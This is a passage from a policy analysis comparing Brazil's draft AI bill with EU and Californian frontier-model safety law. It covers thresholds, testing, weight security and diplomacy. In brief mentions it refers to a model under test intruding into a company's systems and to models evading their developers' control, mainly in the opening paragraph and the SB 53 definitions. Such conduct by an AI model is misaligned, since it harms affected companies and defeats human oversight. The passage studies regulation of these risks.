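The ANPD's case would be weaker still if the developer had run the tests abroad and the model had entered a Brazilian company's systems. Article 1 sets rules for AI systems "in Brazil" and does not mention harm that foreign systems cause there. A model under test would not yet be on sale in Brazil, and its developer might have no office there.

The Brazilian company would also lack the bill's rights for affected people, since Article 4 limits that group to natural persons. It could sue under the Civil Code, which applies with or without the bill. But if the bill did not cover the test, the company could not rely on Article 37 to shift the burden of proof, and the records of what the model did would be on the developer's servers. The company would first have to find out about the intrusion, which might depend on whether the developer disclosed it.

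## What frontier-safety laws require that the bill does not

The European Union and California have passed laws that address the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates AI in general but has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how developers of those models can comply. California's SB 53 (2025) covers only frontier models.

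### Three laws compared

Article 3(65) of the EU Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale. The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

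SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

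| | Brazil's Senate text | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How is the danger defined? | Significant impact on fundamental rights | Large-scale harm specific to the most capable models | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| What triggers the duties? | The developer's own assessment, with no number | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties for companies with revenue over $500 million |
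| What must the developer do? | Mainly document tests, remaining risks and training data | Test, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report incidents |
| Who enforces? | ANPD, with the sector regulators | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general |
| Status | Before the Chamber of Deputies | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |

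The EU and Brazil differ most in what they require of developers before release. An EU developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that its model will reach it. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. In Brazil, the developer would classify its own model and would have to report the result only if a regulator asked.

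SB 53 faces federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

### Four missing duties

Adversarial testing means trying to make a model misbehave, for instance by tricking it into giving instructions for a weapon. Article 55 of the EU Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to do this and to document it. The Code adds evaluation by independent outsiders, with some exceptions. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess their models for catastrophic risk and how they use outside assessors, but it does not prescribe any test. Article 30 of the Brazilian bill only requires a developer to document the tests it has carried out.

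The second missing duty is to protect the model's weights. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. The EU Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the infrastructure it runs on, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. The committee text that Gomes presented lists cybersecurity among the law's foundations (Article 2) and requires companies to guarantee the security of their systems (Article 17), but does not mention model theft. This is the easiest of the four gaps to close without an amendment, because Article 17 leaves the details to regulation, which could include a rule on weights.

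California also requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining which capabilities they consider dangerous, how they look for them and what they will do if they find them. Developers must follow their frameworks, publish any significant change and the reasons for it within 30 days, and avoid false statements about their compliance. Under the EU Code, companies send the framework to the AI Office and publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The nearest Brazilian provision, Article 40, describes a voluntary governance programme with internal and external oversight, plans for reversing harm and encouragement for staff to report irregularities. Companies need not make the programme public, though regulators may count it as a sign of good faith when they set penalties.

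Finally, the bill sets no condition under which a private developer must hold a model back, and it does not require private developers to set risk thresholds. Signatories of the EU Code must decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable and may go ahead only if the model stays within it. Otherwise they must take further measures, which can include restricting, delaying or withdrawing the model. SB 53 works less directly. A large developer sets its own thresholds, reviews them when it decides whether to release a model, and breaks the law if it ignores its own framework.

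These foreign laws also have weaknesses. Neither requires developers to get a licence before release. The EU Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, though Article 55 still binds Meta. In California, a company can write a vague framework that is easy to follow, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Copying SB 53 would therefore give Brazil more information about frontier models but no official limit on how dangerous they may be.

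### Compute thresholds

Both foreign laws use training compute to identify the models that matter. A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the numbers that a model learns and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to adjust the model afterwards.

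Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's 10^26. European law therefore presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, while SB 53 does not treat it as a frontier model. The Brazilian bill sets no compute threshold, so the model's status would depend on how Meta, and perhaps later the ANPD, assessed its effects on fundamental rights.

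The main advantage of a compute threshold is certainty. A developer knows how many chips it is using and for how long, so it can tell months before release whether the law will apply. A regulator can check this without deciding what counts as a "significant impact". A threshold also spares most companies. The research group Epoch AI had identified only about thirty models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, from about a dozen developers. A Brazilian start-up that trained a 70-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens would use less than a tenth of 10^25 FLOP.

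The argument against compute thresholds is that compute is a poor measure of danger. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, matched one of OpenAI's best models on several mathematics and coding tests. By the same formula, applied to the parameters active for each token, training its base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. R1 got much of its ability from further training in step-by-step reasoning, which added comparatively little compute. Developers can also give a small model some of a large model's skills by training it on the large model's answers, which takes a fraction of the compute.

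Thresholds can also become outdated by continuing to cover models that are no longer among the strongest. Llama 3.1 405B was among the strongest open models when Meta released it in July 2024. It remains above the EU's threshold, although far better models were available by December 2026. Thresholds are also limited because no measure of training would have revealed the configuration error behind the 2026 testing incidents. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

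In its opinion on the July 2024 draft of the bill, the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB) argued more broadly that no regulation should rest on technological standards, because it would quickly become obsolete. It said the law should instead regulate how people use the technology. DeepSeek's model supports the argument against technological standards. The argument for regulating use is harder to accept for general-purpose models, since a law that covers only use has little to apply to until someone has used the model to do harm.

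To keep its threshold from becoming obsolete, the EU treats it as a presumption. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, apply the rules to a smaller model or accept a developer's evidence that a larger one is harmless. California's technology department will recommend updates each year from 2027, but the legislature must adopt them. Brazil's bill would need to give the ANPD a power like the Commission's, because Article 78, which Gomes added in December 2024, provides only for periodic studies and opinions on whether the law needs updating. A number written into the statute would stay there until Congress changed it.

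### Whether Brazil needs such rules

Brazilians have debated this question mostly in passing. *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025), a study for Data Privacy Brasil of the Chamber's hearings between May and September 2025, is the best record of the debate. The main topics were the balance between innovation and regulation, data centres, fundamental rights, copyright, digital sovereignty and the choice of regulator. Speakers who focused on risks talked about discrimination, threats to free expression and the protection of children, and catastrophic risk does not appear among the topics.

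The study summarises the speeches without naming the speakers, so someone may have raised the subject briefly without the study recording it. But the researchers also looked for themes that Congress had barely discussed before, and a serious exchange about AI-assisted weapons or loss of control would have qualified. The new themes they found were state-level digital sovereignty, shared computing infrastructure and bioethics committees. Two hearings dealt with AI in public services and critical infrastructure, where severe accidents would have been a natural subject.

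The list of speakers may partly explain the silence. Companies and business groups made up 33.1% of participants, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6% and the technical and scientific community 15%. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta all sent representatives. The list included no organisation that works mainly on catastrophic risk from AI.

Data Privacy Brasil is among those who put present harms first. The study calls for regulation based on the Constitution's principles of dignity and equality, with attention to non-discrimination, and warns against depending on foreign rules. This priority is reasonable in a country where biased software can already affect policing and welfare. It does not rule out duties for frontier developers, but it gives legislators little reason to put political effort into them.

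Some speakers at the hearings warned that regulation could create barriers for new developers and make Brazilian companies less competitive. This concern is a stronger argument against the bill's present wording than against a compute threshold, because the bill's definition of systemic risk could cover small developers, whereas a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would leave out almost every local firm.

Another argument is that Brazilians already benefit, at no cost to their government, from the safeguards that foreign companies adopt for the leading models to comply with EU and Californian law. This is largely true of dangers that are the same everywhere, such as help with making a pathogen. However, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to assess systemic risks "at Union level", so they need not consider an attack on Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's Central Bank. Developers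 also send their confidential reports to the EU's AI Office or to Californian officials, and neither law requires them to share these reports with the ANPD.

On the other side, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur, has come closest to arguing for frontier rules, in his November 2026 remarks on loss of control. He did not demand the four missing duties in those remarks, nor did Senator Alessandro Vieira in his amendments to the general-purpose rules.

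The strongest material for their side comes from the debate on digital sovereignty. Rodrigues and colleagues record a widespread concern that Brazil's dependence on foreign infrastructure and AI limits its autonomy and creates political and economic risks. Speakers concluded that Brazil should invest in its own models and data centres. But dependence is also a reason to examine the foreign models that Brazilian hospitals, banks and ministries use in the meantime, and a Brazilian model would not protect the country from an attack carried out with a foreign one.

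Two proposals from the hearings could bring the bill closer to the foreign laws. One would add the protection of health, safety, and physical and mental integrity to the principles in Article 2, which would support the broad reading of systemic risk. Business representatives proposed the other, a presumption that companies comply with the law if they follow international technical standards and good practice. If the ANPD accepted the EU Code as such a standard, developers who had signed it would have little extra work in Brazil, and the regulator could ask for the documents they had already prepared. The bill already allows agreements to recognise conformity assessments from abroad (Article 34). However, regulators might accept a much weaker standard.

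### Brazil's positions abroad

Brazil's diplomats have acknowledged catastrophic risk more plainly than its legislators. In November 2023 Brazil joined 27 other countries and the EU in the non-binding Bletchley Declaration, which recognises that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration mentions cybersecurity and biotechnology, and gives frontier developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. The Senate's text, passed thirteen months later, does not use the terms "frontier" or "catastrophic" in its rules for general-purpose models.

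Brazil also nominated André de Carvalho, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which reviewed the evidence on such risks. But Brazil did not sign the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit in May 2024, in which 27 countries proposed identifying thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe.

The government has since put more emphasis on development and on a larger role for poorer countries. In July 2025, Brazil hosted the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro, where leaders issued a statement on AI governance that gives the United Nations the central role and stresses access to technology and national sovereignty. Brazil joined an international pledge on sustainable AI at the COP31 climate conference on 16 November 2026, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brasil assina na COP31 pacto global por IA sustentável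 e empregos* (2026).

On 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He also called for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Brazilian bill provides for incident reports, but not for reports of near misses or independent evaluation of frontier models. Xinhua's account of the summit in Barbados mentions no response from Brazil.

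Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, whose countries have the most powerful AI industries, ruled out regulating AI when they met in late September, according to Senado Notícias. C-Level Folha's *Chefe da ONU pede acordo global para conter riscos da IA* (2026) described their rivalry as an obstacle to international rules. Britain is looking outside the UN, and on 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that it would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human control of AI. Brazil is a G20 member, and Article 46 of the bill would have the ANPD represent the country in international AI bodies, under the executive branch's coordination.
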